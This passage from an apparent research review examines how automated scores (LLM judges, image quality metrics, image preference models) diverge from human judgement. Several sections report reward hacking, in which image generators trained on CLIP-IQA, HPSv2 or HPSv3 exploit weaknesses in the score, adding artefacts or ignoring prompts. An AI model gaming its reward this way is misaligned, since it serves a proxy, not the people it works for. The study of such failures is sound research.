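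The estimate also does not show how much variety training removes, although the test supports the direction of the effect. The formula uses the probability of a whole answer, while the test used the average log-probability per token. If β were 0.1, putting 0.57 directly into the formula would give a γ of 6.7. But for answers of 100 tokens, the equivalent weight on the whole answer is 0.0057, which gives a γ of about 1.06.

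Some forms of training reduce variety more than others. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, can leave its outputs either less or more varied than the examples. Prompting can also recover some of the variety that preference training suppresses. When Zhang and colleagues asked for five answers with a probability for each, diversity in creative writing rose 1.6 to 2.1 times compared with asking for one answer directly.

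### Answers over which people differ

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether automated scores follow human opinion on requests with no single right answer. Their title, *Artificial Hivemind*, refers to the similarity they found among the answers of different language models. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to 50 such requests, and 25 votes on each of 500 pairs of answers. They compared these with scores from six reward models and four LLM judges, and with the perplexity of each answer under 56 language models.

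All three kinds of score correlated less well with the average human rating when answers were similar in quality, or when people disagreed strongly about them. Jiang and colleagues argue that a reward model should give similar scores to answers that people like equally on average. If it scores one much higher, training will make that answer more common and the others rarer for no good reason.

A drop in correlation is weak evidence that this happens, because selecting answers of similar quality lowers any correlation with quality. If an unbiased judge's score is the true quality plus random error, and the error has the same spread as quality, the score's correlation with quality is 0.71. Among answers with half the spread in quality, the same judge's correlation falls to 0.45. Strong disagreement among raters can have the same effect, because mixed votes pull average ratings towards the middle.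 The results also don't show whether the judges preferred the more typical answers. Testing that would require comparing the direction of their errors with typicality.

The evidence that models give similar answers has drawn criticism too. Jiang and colleagues reported that 25 models' metaphors about time formed two main clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but the rest included pickpockets, glaciers and calligraphers, and weavers appeared in only 13.6%. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 20% to 32% of answers with different ideas passed the original study's threshold for similarity because they answered the same request. They accept that the answers are concentrated, and their critique does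 not cover the results on reward models and judges.

### Stories, literature reviews and expert readers

LLM judges are especially generous to machine-written stories. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and an LLM scored the same unlabelled stories, some by human authors and some by language models, on 11 aspects of creativity. The LLM's scores differed significantly from the human scores on all 11. The LLM gave every machine-written story a perfect mark on several aspects, including originality, so its scores could not show which of those stories was the most original.

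The clearest comparison with experts comes from *LitReview Arena* (2026), in which experts and a Qwen model judged literature reviews by people and AI systems. The experts ranked the human drafts first, but the Qwen judge gave them an Elo rating of 310 for overall usefulness, compared with 2,490 for GPT-5.2. A gap of 400 Elo points means odds of 10 to 1, so this gap implies that the judge would almost never prefer the human draft. The judge did better at assessing whether a review covered the expected papers, and its scores there had a 0.55 correlation with the experts'. The study suggests that the judge rewarded model-like fluency as if it were quality.

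For fiction, the result depends heavily on which readers set the standard. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) collects studies in which ordinary readers often prefer machine-written texts while literary experts prefer those by professional writers. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) found this split within one experiment. When the AI systems worked only from prompts, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human excerpts for quality, while 516 college-educated general readers preferred the AI excerpts 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the model.

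An LLM judge that favours AI prose could therefore be biased when measured against the trained readers' preferences but roughly right when measured against the general readers'. However, the general readers barely agreed with one another, with a kappa for writing quality of 0.08, compared with 0.41 among the trained readers. Their majority preference is therefore a poor guide to what any one of them would choose. The trained readers' preference also depended on how the AI was trained. The paper's main finding is that readers preferred the output of models trained on copyrighted books to the work of expert writers.

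## Image quality scores for copied and restored photographs

Most no-reference metrics rate blurry images lower, and noise, over-sharpening and invented texture can all raise their scores. PSNR and SSIM, which compare an image with its original, favour smooth pictures instead.

### How the metrics score a picture

BRISQUE and NIQE rely on a regularity in ordinary photographs. Brightness varies widely from picture to picture, but the difference between a pixel and its immediate surroundings follows a similar bell-shaped curve in most undistorted photographs. For a pixel of brightness I, in a small area with average brightness μ and standard deviation σ, both metrics calculate:

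normalised value = (I − μ) / (σ + 1)

A pixel with a brightness of 130, in an area with an average of 120 and a standard deviation of 9, gets a value of 1. Distortion changes the shape of the curve that shows how these values are distributed across the image. For example, blur makes the peak sharper, while random noise brings the curve closer to a normal distribution.

BRISQUE describes the curve, and the way neighbouring values vary together, in 36 numbers. A regression fitted to human ratings converts them into a score. NIQE needs no ratings, as Gao, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preference-Guided Debiasing for No-Reference Enhancement Image Quality Assessment*. Its developers modelled the same kind of numbers in undistorted photographs, and the score is the distance between that model and the new picture. With only one number to compare, the distance would be:

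distance = |m₁ − m₂| / √((v₁ + v₂) / 2)

Here m₁ and v₁ are the number's mean and variance across patches of undistorted photographs, and m₂ and v₂ are the same for the new picture. If the means are 2.0 and 2.6 and the variances are 0.04 and 0.14, the distance is 2. In principle, a picture can score badly by being too smooth or too rough. Lower scores are better on both metrics.

MUSIQ and MANIQA are neural networks that predict the average rating people would give a picture. MUSIQ processes the picture at several sizes so it can detect overall composition and fine flaws. A common version was trained on KonIQ-10k, a collection of more than 10,000 ordinary photographs with human ratings. MANIQA combines information from different parts of the picture and different kinds of visual feature.

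CLIP-IQA needs no quality ratings. It uses CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions, and compares the picture with two opposite prompts, "Good photo." and "Bad photo." If the picture's scaled similarities to them are g and b, then:

score = e^g / (e^g + e^b)

This is the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model, applied to the difference between g and b. On MUSIQ, MANIQA and CLIP-IQA, higher scores are better.

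### A picture copied over and over

In *Banana100*, Tang, Arunshankar and colleagues (2026) asked Google's image editor Nano Banana Pro to copy a picture exactly, then to copy the copy, and so on for 100 steps. They did this five times for each of 12 AI-generated pictures. Small errors accumulated, and the noise was obvious after 5 to 10 steps. The full dataset, which also includes runs with other editing instructions, contains 28,000 images.

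One picture's BRISQUE score improved from 34.1 for the clean original to −9.8 for the 20th copy, even though severe noise had spread across it. Some of this 44-point change may come from cropping and resizing, which the editor does when it first copies a picture. One original shrank from 5,632 × 3,072 pixels to 2,816 × 1,504 at the default setting. BRISQUE scores also vary about as much between clean pictures. Two originals with no visible noise scored −3.2 and 41.1.

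The systematic test avoids the cropping problem by comparing later copies with the first copy. A metric passed if it scored the 5th, 10th and 20th copies below the first for all 12 pictures.

| Metric | Result |
|---|---|
| BRISQUE, NIQE, MUSIQ, MANIQA, CLIP-IQA and 16 others | Failed: each scored at least one later copy above the first |
| RALI | Passed, but its scores fluctuated when the editor added different fruits to a picture |
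| VisualQuality-R1 | Passed, but gave some scores below its stated minimum of 1 |

The paper tested 21 metrics from pyiqa, a software library, and all of them failed. It sometimes gives the total as 23 because it also counts RALI and VisualQuality-R1, which are built on large vision-language models. The 21 metrics rated noisy images above clean ones only for some pictures, and each metric failed on a different set, although the introduction states the finding without this limit. The test was strict, since one wrong result in 36 comparisons was enough to fail. The paper shows each metric's results as coloured grids without numbers, so it gives no exact ranking of the 21.

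Tang and colleagues collected no human ratings because they considered the decline obvious to the naked eye. That is a safe assumption for the 20th copy but less so for the 5th. The image editor's summaries of its own reasoning did not mention noise or artefacts in the picture it was copying until step 20 to 37 on average, depending on the picture.

### Why noise can score well

Tang and colleagues suggest that the metrics failed because their developers trained them mainly on artificial distortions, which look different from this noise. That cannot be the whole explanation, because KonIQ-10k, which they cite as an example, consists of ordinary photographs with naturally occurring flaws. NIQE's model also comes entirely from undistorted photographs.

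For BRISQUE and NIQE, the normalising step may be part of the cause, because it removes most of the information about how strong the noise is. Suppose a plain wall has faint grain with a standard deviation of 4. A pixel 4 levels brighter than its surroundings gets a value of 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. If the grain is five times as strong, a pixel 20 levels brighter gets 20/(20 + 1), or 0.95. The wall looks far worse, but the normalised values hardly change. The metrics can still detect noise in which each pixel varies independently, because neighbouring pixels in real texture tend to vary together. Neighbouring pixels in noise from an image model might also vary together to some extent, so the metrics might treat that noise as texture.

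Other image models left different flaws. Nano Banana 2 Fast added wrinkles that followed the outlines of objects, FLUX.2 added scattered dots, and Qwen Image Edit simplified textures and duplicated some objects. Two of the library's metrics, PI and PIQE, detected the decline in quality in every picture that Qwen copied, but missed it in almost every picture that Nano Banana 2 Fast copied. This pattern would arise if both metrics gave higher scores to images with more fine detail, since Qwen removed detail and Nano Banana 2 Fast added it.

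### Human choices between enlarged photographs

Super-resolution models enlarge a small image and fill in detail it lacks. In *Bridging the Perception Gap in Image Super-Resolution Evaluation*, Su, Rocafort and colleagues (2025) used seven of them to enlarge 312 images to four times their width and height. With the full-size originals, this made 2,496 images. At least 15 people judged each pair of versions of the same scene, choosing the one that looked better. The researchers used these choices to score every version, then compared the scores with those from automated metrics.

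The table gives results for two of the test sets. A rank correlation of 1 means the metric ranked the versions of a scene in the same order as people did, and −1 means the reverse order. The last two columns show how often the metric's top-ranked version was also people's top choice.

| Metric | Uses the original? | Rank correlation, DIV2K | Rank correlation, RealSR | Same top choice, DIV2K | Same top choice, RealSR |
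|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Yes | −0.08 | −0.12 | 19% | 5% |
| SSIM | Yes | −0.35 | −0.22 | 5% | 4% |
| NIQE | No | 0.52 | 0.26 | 44% | 47% |
| CLIP-IQA | No | 0.59 | 0.38 | 50% | 58% |
| MANIQA | No | 0.55 | 0.19 | 47% | 32% |

CLIP-IQA's 0.59 means it would agree with people on roughly 70% of pairs, while MANIQA's 0.19 on RealSR corresponds to only about 56%. SSIM matched people's favourite of the seven models in 5% of cases or fewer, whereas picking a model at random would match it about 14% of the time.

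PSNR and SSIM are poor measures of restoration quality because they reward averaging the possible originals. Suppose a small image fits two originals equally well, and a certain pixel has a brightness of 0 in one and 100 in the other. A model that picks one of these values is wrong half the time, with a squared error of 10,000, so its mean squared error is 5,000. A model that always outputs a grey of 50 has a mean squared error of 2,500. Over many such pixels, the grey version's PSNR is 3 decibels higher, although it replaces fine stripes with a flat patch. SSIM isn't based on squared error alone, but it also tends to penalise realistic detail that doesn't line up with the original.

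This was less of a problem with older software. On BSD-SR, a test set of images from early super-resolution models, SSIM's rank correlation with human ratings was 0.95, compared with 0.67 for NIQE. Early models differed mainly in how much of the picture they blurred or distorted, so the version closest to the original usually looked best. Newer models can produce several convincing versions of the same hair or brickwork. The original may also be poor, which Su and colleagues think is one reason even more advanced full-reference metrics did badly on RealSR.

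The positive correlations for no-reference metrics do not show that they judge detail well. People tend to prefer newer models, which also add more detail, so a metric that only rewarded detail would often agree with people. Su and colleagues show that this agreement fails for images containing written characters. CLIP-IQA did not penalise versions that got the characters wrong, because it had no original to compare them with.

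### Sharpening and invented detail

Ordinary photo-editing tools can exploit the preference for detail. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered*, raised no-reference scores with unsharp masking, a standard sharpening filter. The filter blurs a copy of the picture, subtracts it from the original and adds some of the difference back:

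sharpened = original + k · (original − blurred)

For example, an edge might separate a dark area with a brightness of 100 from a light area with a brightness of 140. Close to the edge, blurring changes these values to 110 and 130. If k is 1, the filter changes the original values to 90 and 150, so the contrast across the edge grows from 40 to 60. The filter has exaggerated what was already there, including any noise, without recovering lost detail.

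Yu and colleagues also raised scores by switching anti-aliasing on or off when shrinking a picture. Anti-aliasing removes detail too fine for the smaller size. Without it, that detail turns into jagged edges and false patterns, which a metric can score as sharpness.

Their examples show that such tricks can work, but not how often. Some of the extra points may be deserved, because people often like mild sharpening. The clearer failures are images with excessive sharpening or invented texture, which often scored higher even though Yu and colleagues found them unpleasant to look at.

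Detail invented when a photograph is enlarged can look pleasant and still be wrong. Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, showed 200 people 540 enlarged photographs next to the originals and asked them to rate how much content each enlargement had altered or invented, ignoring differences in sharpness and noise. Their ratings had a rank correlation of −0.01 with MUSIQ and 0.17 with CLIP-IQA. Low correlations are to be expected for these two metrics, since neither uses the original, but the correlations were also only 0.16 for PSNR and 0.01 for SSIM, which do use it.

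A language model given both images did much better. When Ryou and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL to rate the invented content directly, its ratings correlated at 0.50 with people's. Their own method, VHA, raised this to 0.62. It uses the model to write questions about each image, such as what a sign reads, and checks whether the same answers fit the other image.

### Scores that do favour smooth images

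The same study shows how differently PSNR and MUSIQ score blurry images. The researchers enlarged photographs from RealSR with bicubic interpolation, a simple method that estimates new pixels from their neighbours and leaves the picture blurry. They compared the results with the output of six modern super-resolution models.

| Metric | Bicubic enlargement | Six modern models |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 25.5 | 21.5 to 23.9 |
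| MUSIQ | 25.8 | 65.0 to 70.0 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.31 | 0.58 to 0.69 |

The blurry version had the highest PSNR and by far the lowest MUSIQ and CLIP-IQA scores.

The clearest case of a no-reference score favouring smooth images comes from *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (Fukiage, 2026), though the score is not a standard metric. Diffusion models learn to make pictures by removing noise, so one way to score a picture is to add noise to it and measure the model's error in predicting that noise. A low error suggests that the model assigns a high probability to the picture, much as low perplexity suggests that a language model assigns a high probability to a text.

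Fukiage tested the error of five diffusion models as a measure of quality on CSIQ, a set of distorted photographs that people had rated. For added noise, the error rose as people's ratings fell, as it should. For blur, JPEG compression and reduced contrast, the error tended to fall as the ratings fell. Smooth areas are easier to predict, whether or not they belong in the picture. Deleting a shadow from a computer-generated scene also reduced the error, although it made the scene physically wrong.

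The bias largely disappears when two pictures are equally smooth. In the main experiments, Fukiage turned the eyes and mouth upside down in photographs of faces and swapped shadows or reflections between objects in computer-generated scenes. These edits kept most of the original pixels. Across 25 image and video models, the median correlation between the change in error and the drop in human naturalness ratings was 0.75 for faces and 0.33 for scenes.

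Five standard no-reference metrics, including BRISQUE, NIQE and MUSIQ, had median correlations of only 0.09 and 0.01 on the same pictures. This shows that a metric for blur and noise can fail to detect an upside-down mouth. It is not evidence that the metrics give smooth images higher scores, because the edits barely changed how smooth the pictures were.

*Banana100* provides weaker evidence. Tang and colleagues single out PI and PIQE for detecting the decline in every picture that Qwen copied, which suggests that some other metrics gave higher scores to at least a few of Qwen's simplified textures. Metrics therefore tend to give higher scores to detail, but not every metric does so for every picture.

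No-reference metrics can also rank the same methods in opposite orders. *ScaleResfusion* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training a restoration model, one starting from the degraded image alone and the other from the image with noise added. On all three test sets, the first scored better on NIQE and the second scored better on MUSIQ. On DRealSR, for example, their NIQE scores were 6.2 and 7.0 (lower is better), and their MUSIQ scores were 55.6 and 62.4 (higher is better).

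The same study illustrates the trade-off between closeness to the original and apparent quality. Shi and colleagues gave their model extra training against a second network trained to tell restored images from real ones. On DRealSR, this raised MUSIQ from 62.4 to 65.2 but reduced PSNR from 29.8 to 28.3. The scores moved in the same directions on three other test sets. In a user study with 1,756 comparisons, people chose the system 71.8% of the time when it was compared directly with a rival. The study's reported results don't compare the versions with and without the extra training, so they don't show which score was right.

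### Quality scores as training rewards

Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FinPercep-RM*, trained three super-resolution models to raise their scores on CLIP-IQA, a no-reference metric, then repeated the training with their own reward model, FinPercep-RM. The table gives the results for one model, DiT4SR, on RealSR. LIQE is another no-reference metric, while LPIPS measures how far an image is from the original by comparing features from a neural network.

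| Score | Before | After training on CLIP-IQA | After training on FinPercep-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-IQA | 0.550 | 0.596 | 0.598 |
| MUSIQ | 68.1 | 66.8 | 70.9 |
| MANIQA | 0.661 | 0.642 | 0.678 |
| LIQE | 3.98 | 3.86 | 4.29 |
| LPIPS (lower is better) | 0.319 | 0.332 | 0.302 |

For all three models on all four test sets, training on CLIP-IQA raised the CLIP-IQA score and made every other reported score worse (the study reports LPIPS for only two of the sets). The result did not depend on the training algorithm. On another test set, RealLQ250, two alternatives to the main algorithm raised DiT4SR's CLIP-IQA score from 0.578 to about 0.59 but reduced its MANIQA score from 0.632 to 0.608 and 0.602.

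This is reward hacking, but its measured effects were small. MUSIQ fell by about 1.2 points on average, whereas the modern models in the comparison by Ryou and colleagues scored 39 to 44 points above bicubic enlargement. CLIP-IQA rose by only 0.005 to 0.046. But average scores can understate the damage if the flaws are confined to small areas. Liu and colleagues show examples where training on CLIP-IQA left local artefacts and an unrealistic, painterly look.

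Training on CLIP-IQA probably did more than sharpen the images. Yu and colleagues found that learned no-reference metrics tend to reward sharpening, so sharpening alone should have raised the MUSIQ and MANIQA scores too. Both scores fell, which suggests that the model exploited a weakness more specific to CLIP-IQA.

In a user study, people preferred DiT4SR trained on FinPercep-RM to the untrained version 78.9% of the time for realism and 76.8% of the time for fidelity. The study did not include the version trained on CLIP-IQA, so the claim that its images became worse rests on other metrics and examples.

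### Rewards that locate flaws

FinPercep-RM starts from CLIP-IQA and adds a second output, a map of where the picture looks wrong. To train it, Liu and colleagues pasted regions from super-resolution outputs into 30,000 clean photographs. Because they had the clean versions, they could calculate how much each part had changed. The overall score depends on the map, so a small flaw can lower the score.

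The reward model also learns to rank three versions of each picture: the clean original, the patched version and the full super-resolution output. The loss for this part is:

loss = max(0, a − (patched − output)) + max(0, b − (original − patched))

The terms in the inner brackets are scores, and a and b are the minimum gaps between them. Suppose both gaps are 0.10 and the scores are 0.70 for the original, 0.68 for the patched version and 0.55 for the output. The patched version scores far enough above the output, but the original scores only 0.02 above the patched version, so the loss is 0.08. This loss assumes that the original is always best. Su and colleagues found that modern outputs can look better than a poor original, so the assumption is safe only if the originals are good.

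The more sensitive reward also made training less stable, so Liu and colleagues began with plain CLIP-IQA and moved in stages to stricter versions of FinPercep-RM. On RealLQ250, DiT4SR's MUSIQ score was 71.8 before training, 72.0 after training without these stages and 73.5 with them. Most of that gain therefore depended on the staged schedule as well as the reward.

A metric trained on the output of a few photo-enhancement programs may also learn to recognise each program's style and use it as a proxy for quality. Gao and colleagues use one network to identify the style and another to estimate its effect on the metric's internal features, then subtract that effect before calculating the score. Fein and colleagues use a similar subtraction to reduce length bias in reward models for text.

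### Combining a quality score with the original

A preference for sharpness can be useful in training if another reward limits invented detail. Ryou and colleagues trained a super-resolution model, VOSR, with two extra rewards, MUSIQ and VHA+. VHA+ is a small network that compares the output with the original and predicts the VHA score for invented content. They included MUSIQ because penalizing invented content could by itself lead to blurry images, which contain very little of it.

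On RealSR, MUSIQ rose from 70.0 to 71.0 and PSNR from 23.8 to 24.3, so the images became closer to the originals without losing apparent quality. The reduction in invented content is less certain. VHA+, the score used in training, fell from 0.93 to 0.64, but the score from the full VHA method, which VHA+ imitates on the same scale, fell only from 1.02 to 0.95. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore be specific to VHA+, as access to the original does not prevent reward hacking.

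People who train super-resolution models often already have the originals, because they make their small training images by degrading good photographs. Su and colleagues use the originals in a metric called RQI, which compares two versions of a scene and predicts the difference in their human ratings. The predicted difference can be positive or negative, so an output can score higher than its original. RQI's rank correlation with people's choices was 0.74 on DIV2K and 0.50 on RealSR, higher than that of any metric in the earlier table.

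When Su and colleagues added RQI to the training of the super-resolution model SeeSR, its PSNR on DIV2K rose from 23.0 to 23.4 and its CLIP-IQA score from 0.634 to 0.654. For another model, PiSA-SR, CLIP-IQA rose from 0.635 to 0.657 but PSNR fell from 23.8 to 23.5. Scores for a third, SwinIR, barely changed, which they attribute to its weaker ability to generate new detail.

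## Image preference models and the polished look

An image preference model scores pictures generated from written prompts. It is trained on people's choices between generated pictures, whereas metrics for restored photographs measure flaws such as blur and noise. Developers use preference models to compare and train image generators. The widely used models tend to give higher scores to attractive faces, and some also to vivid colours and happy expressions. People often prefer these features too, but some of the models reward them even when the prompt specifies the opposite.

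### From human choices to a score

PickScore was trained on choices made by users of a public web app. In the app, described in *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), a user types a prompt, sees two pictures, and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected picture with a new one and the user chooses again.

The researchers used 583,747 of these choices to fine-tune CLIP, the model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP turns the prompt and the picture into two lists of numbers, or vectors, and PickScore combines them:

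score = T × (prompt vector · picture vector)

The dot is the inner product, which is larger when the two vectors are more alike, and T is a constant learned in training. Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the difference between two pictures' scores into a probability that each is preferred. The target is 100% for the chosen picture, or 50% each after a tie.

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked trained annotators to rate each picture and then rank four to nine pictures made from the same prompt. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes the data behind HPSv2 and HPSv3, two versions of the Human Preference Score. The table compares all four models.

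| Model | Built on | Training data | What the raters considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP | 583,747 choices | Which picture they personally preferred |
| ImageReward | BLIP, another image–text model | 136,892 pairs | Match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness |
| HPSv2 | CLIP | 798,000 choices | Personal appeal, match to the prompt and quality |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, a language model that reads images | More than 1 million pairs | Same as HPSv2 |

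The LAION aesthetics predictor, an older and simpler tool, estimates how highly people would rate a picture's looks. It uses the picture's CLIP vector but not the prompt, so its score doesn't measure whether the picture shows what the user wanted. On PickScore's test set, it matched users' choices 56.8% of the time, no better than random guessing under the study's rules for ties. PickScore matched them 70.5% of the time, slightly more often than people judging pictures made for someone else's prompt (68.0%). The audit *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) concluded that the LAION predictor reflects imperial, realist and male tastes.

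### Prompts that ask for an unattractive picture

An artist might want harsh lighting, clashing colours or a blurred figure, so the better-looking picture is sometimes the wrong one. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested whether preference models respect such requests. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model add two to four features that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting. Ten image generators then each made a picture from every original caption and every altered one. The preference models scored both pictures against the altered caption, so the picture with the requested flaws should usually have won.

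In one example, the caption specified poor lighting and a noisy, low-quality image. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the picture that matched the caption and 11.56 to an attractive one that did not. The table shows how often each model chose the correct picture.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BLIP (no preference training) | 96.5% |
| CLIP (no preference training) | 91.3% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 85.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
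| HPS (first version) | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS (another preference model) | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

Ratings from Qwen3-VL, a language model, determined which picture counted as correct. They agreed well with people's ratings (weighted kappa 0.80). CLIP and BLIP did well, so models of this kind can match the altered captions with pictures. Guo and colleagues therefore blame the preference training.

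That explanation fits HPSv3, which scored below chance, but the case against PickScore is weak. PickScore did as well as GPT-5 Chat, although GPT-5 Chat would have scored higher if the study had not counted its ties as choices of the more attractive picture. Judging from the reported figures, the less attractive picture was also nearly always the correct one. A judge that ignored the caption and always chose the less attractive picture would have scored close to 100%, so high accuracy on this test does not prove that a model follows prompts.

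Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 real photographs with deliberate effects, such as blur or grain, from a photography dataset. For each photograph, they wrote a caption that included the effect, then generated a clean picture from a caption that left it out. HPSv3 scored both images against the caption that included the effect and gave the clean picture 5.90 points more on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was 13.2 points for effects that imitate worn or damaged film and about 8 for intentional blur.

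Some of this gap might arise because it compares photographs with AI images, which HPSv3 may score higher whatever the caption. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, which would have ranked tenth of 12 on HPSv3's leaderboard of image generators. But lower scores for photographs in general would not explain why the gap was more than twice as large for film damage as for the average effect.

A test of emotions avoids the problem because the same AI editor made both pictures. The researchers generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad. When the prompt asked for one of these emotions, HPSv3 chose the matching face over the happy one only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. The corresponding rates were 70%, 64% and 88% for HPSv2, and 96%, 79% and 95% for BLIP.

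### Attractive faces

Most preference models also give higher scores to attractive people. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) first had 47 people rank 20 sets of four faces. They told participants the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by image quality and others by aesthetic preference, and everyone then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

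To rule out differences between real and generated images, the researchers compared only the two real photographs in each set. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when told to judge image quality (p = 0.002). The tendency was stronger among those told to use their aesthetic preference (p = 0.03). However, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their ranking may have influenced the rating.

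The researchers then tested the preference models on edited photographs. They started with 100 celebrity portraits and used an image editor to strengthen or weaken 40 features one at a time, including "attractive", "young" and "pointy nose". The table shows the correlation between the strength of the "attractive" edit and the score each model gave the photo when it was paired with the caption "a photo of a face".

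| Model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 |
| PickScore | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 |
| MPS | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | 0.30 |

"Attractive" had the strongest correlation of all 40 features for every model except ImageReward, where it came fourth, and CLIP and the LAION predictor, where it was not in the top five. These figures measure the effect of editing a face, not people's ratings of it, and the editor may have changed age or skin texture along with attractiveness. On unedited photographs, HPSv3's score correlated at 0.35 with people's ratings of attractiveness in one dataset and with a yes-or-no attractiveness label in another.

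The correlations were also lower in ordinary use. Across 50,000 faces generated from varied prompts, predicted attractiveness correlated with score at between 0.07 and 0.35, depending on the preference model and the generator. Attractiveness therefore explained at most about 12% of the variation in scores.

ImageReward's weaker bias disappeared when a language model wrote a specific caption for each picture. Mannering and colleagues suggest this is because the instructions to its raters put the least emphasis on personal taste. Their experiment supports this, because asking people about quality reduced their bias. ImageReward's raters also scored each picture before ranking it, which may have made them look more carefully. But ImageReward is built on BLIP, while PickScore and HPSv2.1 are built on CLIP, so the instructions may not be the whole explanation. Despite its weaker bias, ImageReward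 was not especially good at following Guo and colleagues' altered captions, and PickScore did better.

A public leaderboard based on votes could reward the same bias. To test this, the researchers used their participants' rankings to simulate 10,000 contests between a team of attractive AI faces and a team of less attractive real ones. The AI team finished 124 Elo points ahead, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. The simulation shows that a leaderboard could be vulnerable, but it does not measure the effect on any existing one.

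### Training on a preference score

If a developer trains an image generator on one of these scores, the generator can learn to ignore requests for an unattractive picture. Mannering and colleagues gave the generator PixArt-α the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used HPSv2.1 to guide its output. An automated rater scored the faces' attractiveness at 0.15 out of 1 before the guidance and 0.87 after. HPSv2.1's score rose as the pictures moved further from the prompt.

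Guo and colleagues found a similar effect in DanceFlux, a version of the Flux generator trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores. For about 64% of the altered captions, DanceFlux's picture matched the request no better than the picture it made from the ordinary caption. It was also worse than Flux at drawing angry faces but better at drawing happy ones. By contrast, a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained on PickScore was not significantly worse than the original at following the altered captions.

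In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained two sizes of the image generator Janus-Pro with HPSv2 as the reward. The pictures became over-saturated and less realistic, with flaws such as duplicated limbs and bent tennis rackets. Rewards that checked only whether the right objects were present led to simpler scenes but similar flaws.

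To find out why, Hong and colleagues tested the scores on 202 pairs of pictures in which people had marked one as flawed. HPSv2 scored the flawless picture higher 53% of the time, which is close to chance. The figure was 68% for ImageReward, 42% for the LAION predictor and 39% for MANIQA, one of the metrics of technical quality. Training a generator on HPSv2 therefore does little to penalize such flaws.

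The damage depended on the generator. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings, from 0 to 1, of the trained models' pictures. The object detector rewards pictures that include the objects named in the prompt, and Hong and colleagues designed the ArtifactReward reward to penalise flaws.

| Training reward | Realism, small model | Looks, small model | Realism, large model | Looks, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
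| None | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPSv2 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPSv2 and object detector | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPSv2 and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Training on HPSv2 alone made the large model's pictures less realistic but the small model's more realistic. The small model started from a much lower level, so it may have had more to gain from training on any measure of quality. People did not rate the trained models' pictures, so these results depend on GPT-4o's judgement.

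*Follow-Your-Preference* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a study of inpainting, which fills in a missing part of a picture, also found that the starting model matters. The researchers generated 16 versions of each missing area and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a preference pair for training. With HPSv2 as the judge, BrushNet produced excessively bright pictures with unnatural colours, while FLUX.1 Fill produced pleasing ones. They explain that BrushNet's pictures were already vivid, so the push towards colour spoiled them, while it improved FLUX.1 Fill's plain ones.

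Yuan and colleagues, in a longer version of the study, had GPT-4 score the brightness, composition and colour of the results.

| Model trained | Judge | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrushNet | HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| BrushNet | PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | HPSv2 | 76.6 | 74.5 | 71.0 |
| FLUX.1 Fill | PickScore | 76.1 | 73.5 | 69.8 |

The choice of judge changed the colour score by almost 11 points in BrushNet but by only about 1 in FLUX.1 Fill. This may be partly because the training changed FLUX.1 Fill less. With the same settings, training on HPSv2 raised BrushNet's HPSv2 score on the main test set by 0.31 and FLUX.1 Fill's by only 0.13. FLUX.1 Fill might also produce garish pictures if trained harder.

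HPSv2 probably favours colourful pictures because of its training data. In a sample of 1,000 pairs, GPT-4 scored the pictures people had chosen 4.1 points higher for colour than the ones they had rejected. The difference in PickScore's data was −0.2 points. A difference this small suggests that PickScore's raters had no clear preference about colour, although Yuan and colleagues say that PickScore favours dim and muted pictures.

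Training with HPSv3 as the reward can lead to images that ignore the user's prompt. *Learning Sampling Parameters for Diffusion Models* (Lim and Gandelsman, 2026) used this reward to train a language model to rewrite users' prompts for Flux. HPSv3 scored pictures from the rewritten prompts higher than the ordinary ones 67.5% of the time, but Gemini, judging both looks and how well the pictures followed the original prompt, preferred them only 12.5% of the time. For one prompt that asked for a black-and-white film image, HPSv3 gave 10.95 to a colour picture and 9.28 to a black-and-white one.

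### Ensembles and other remedies

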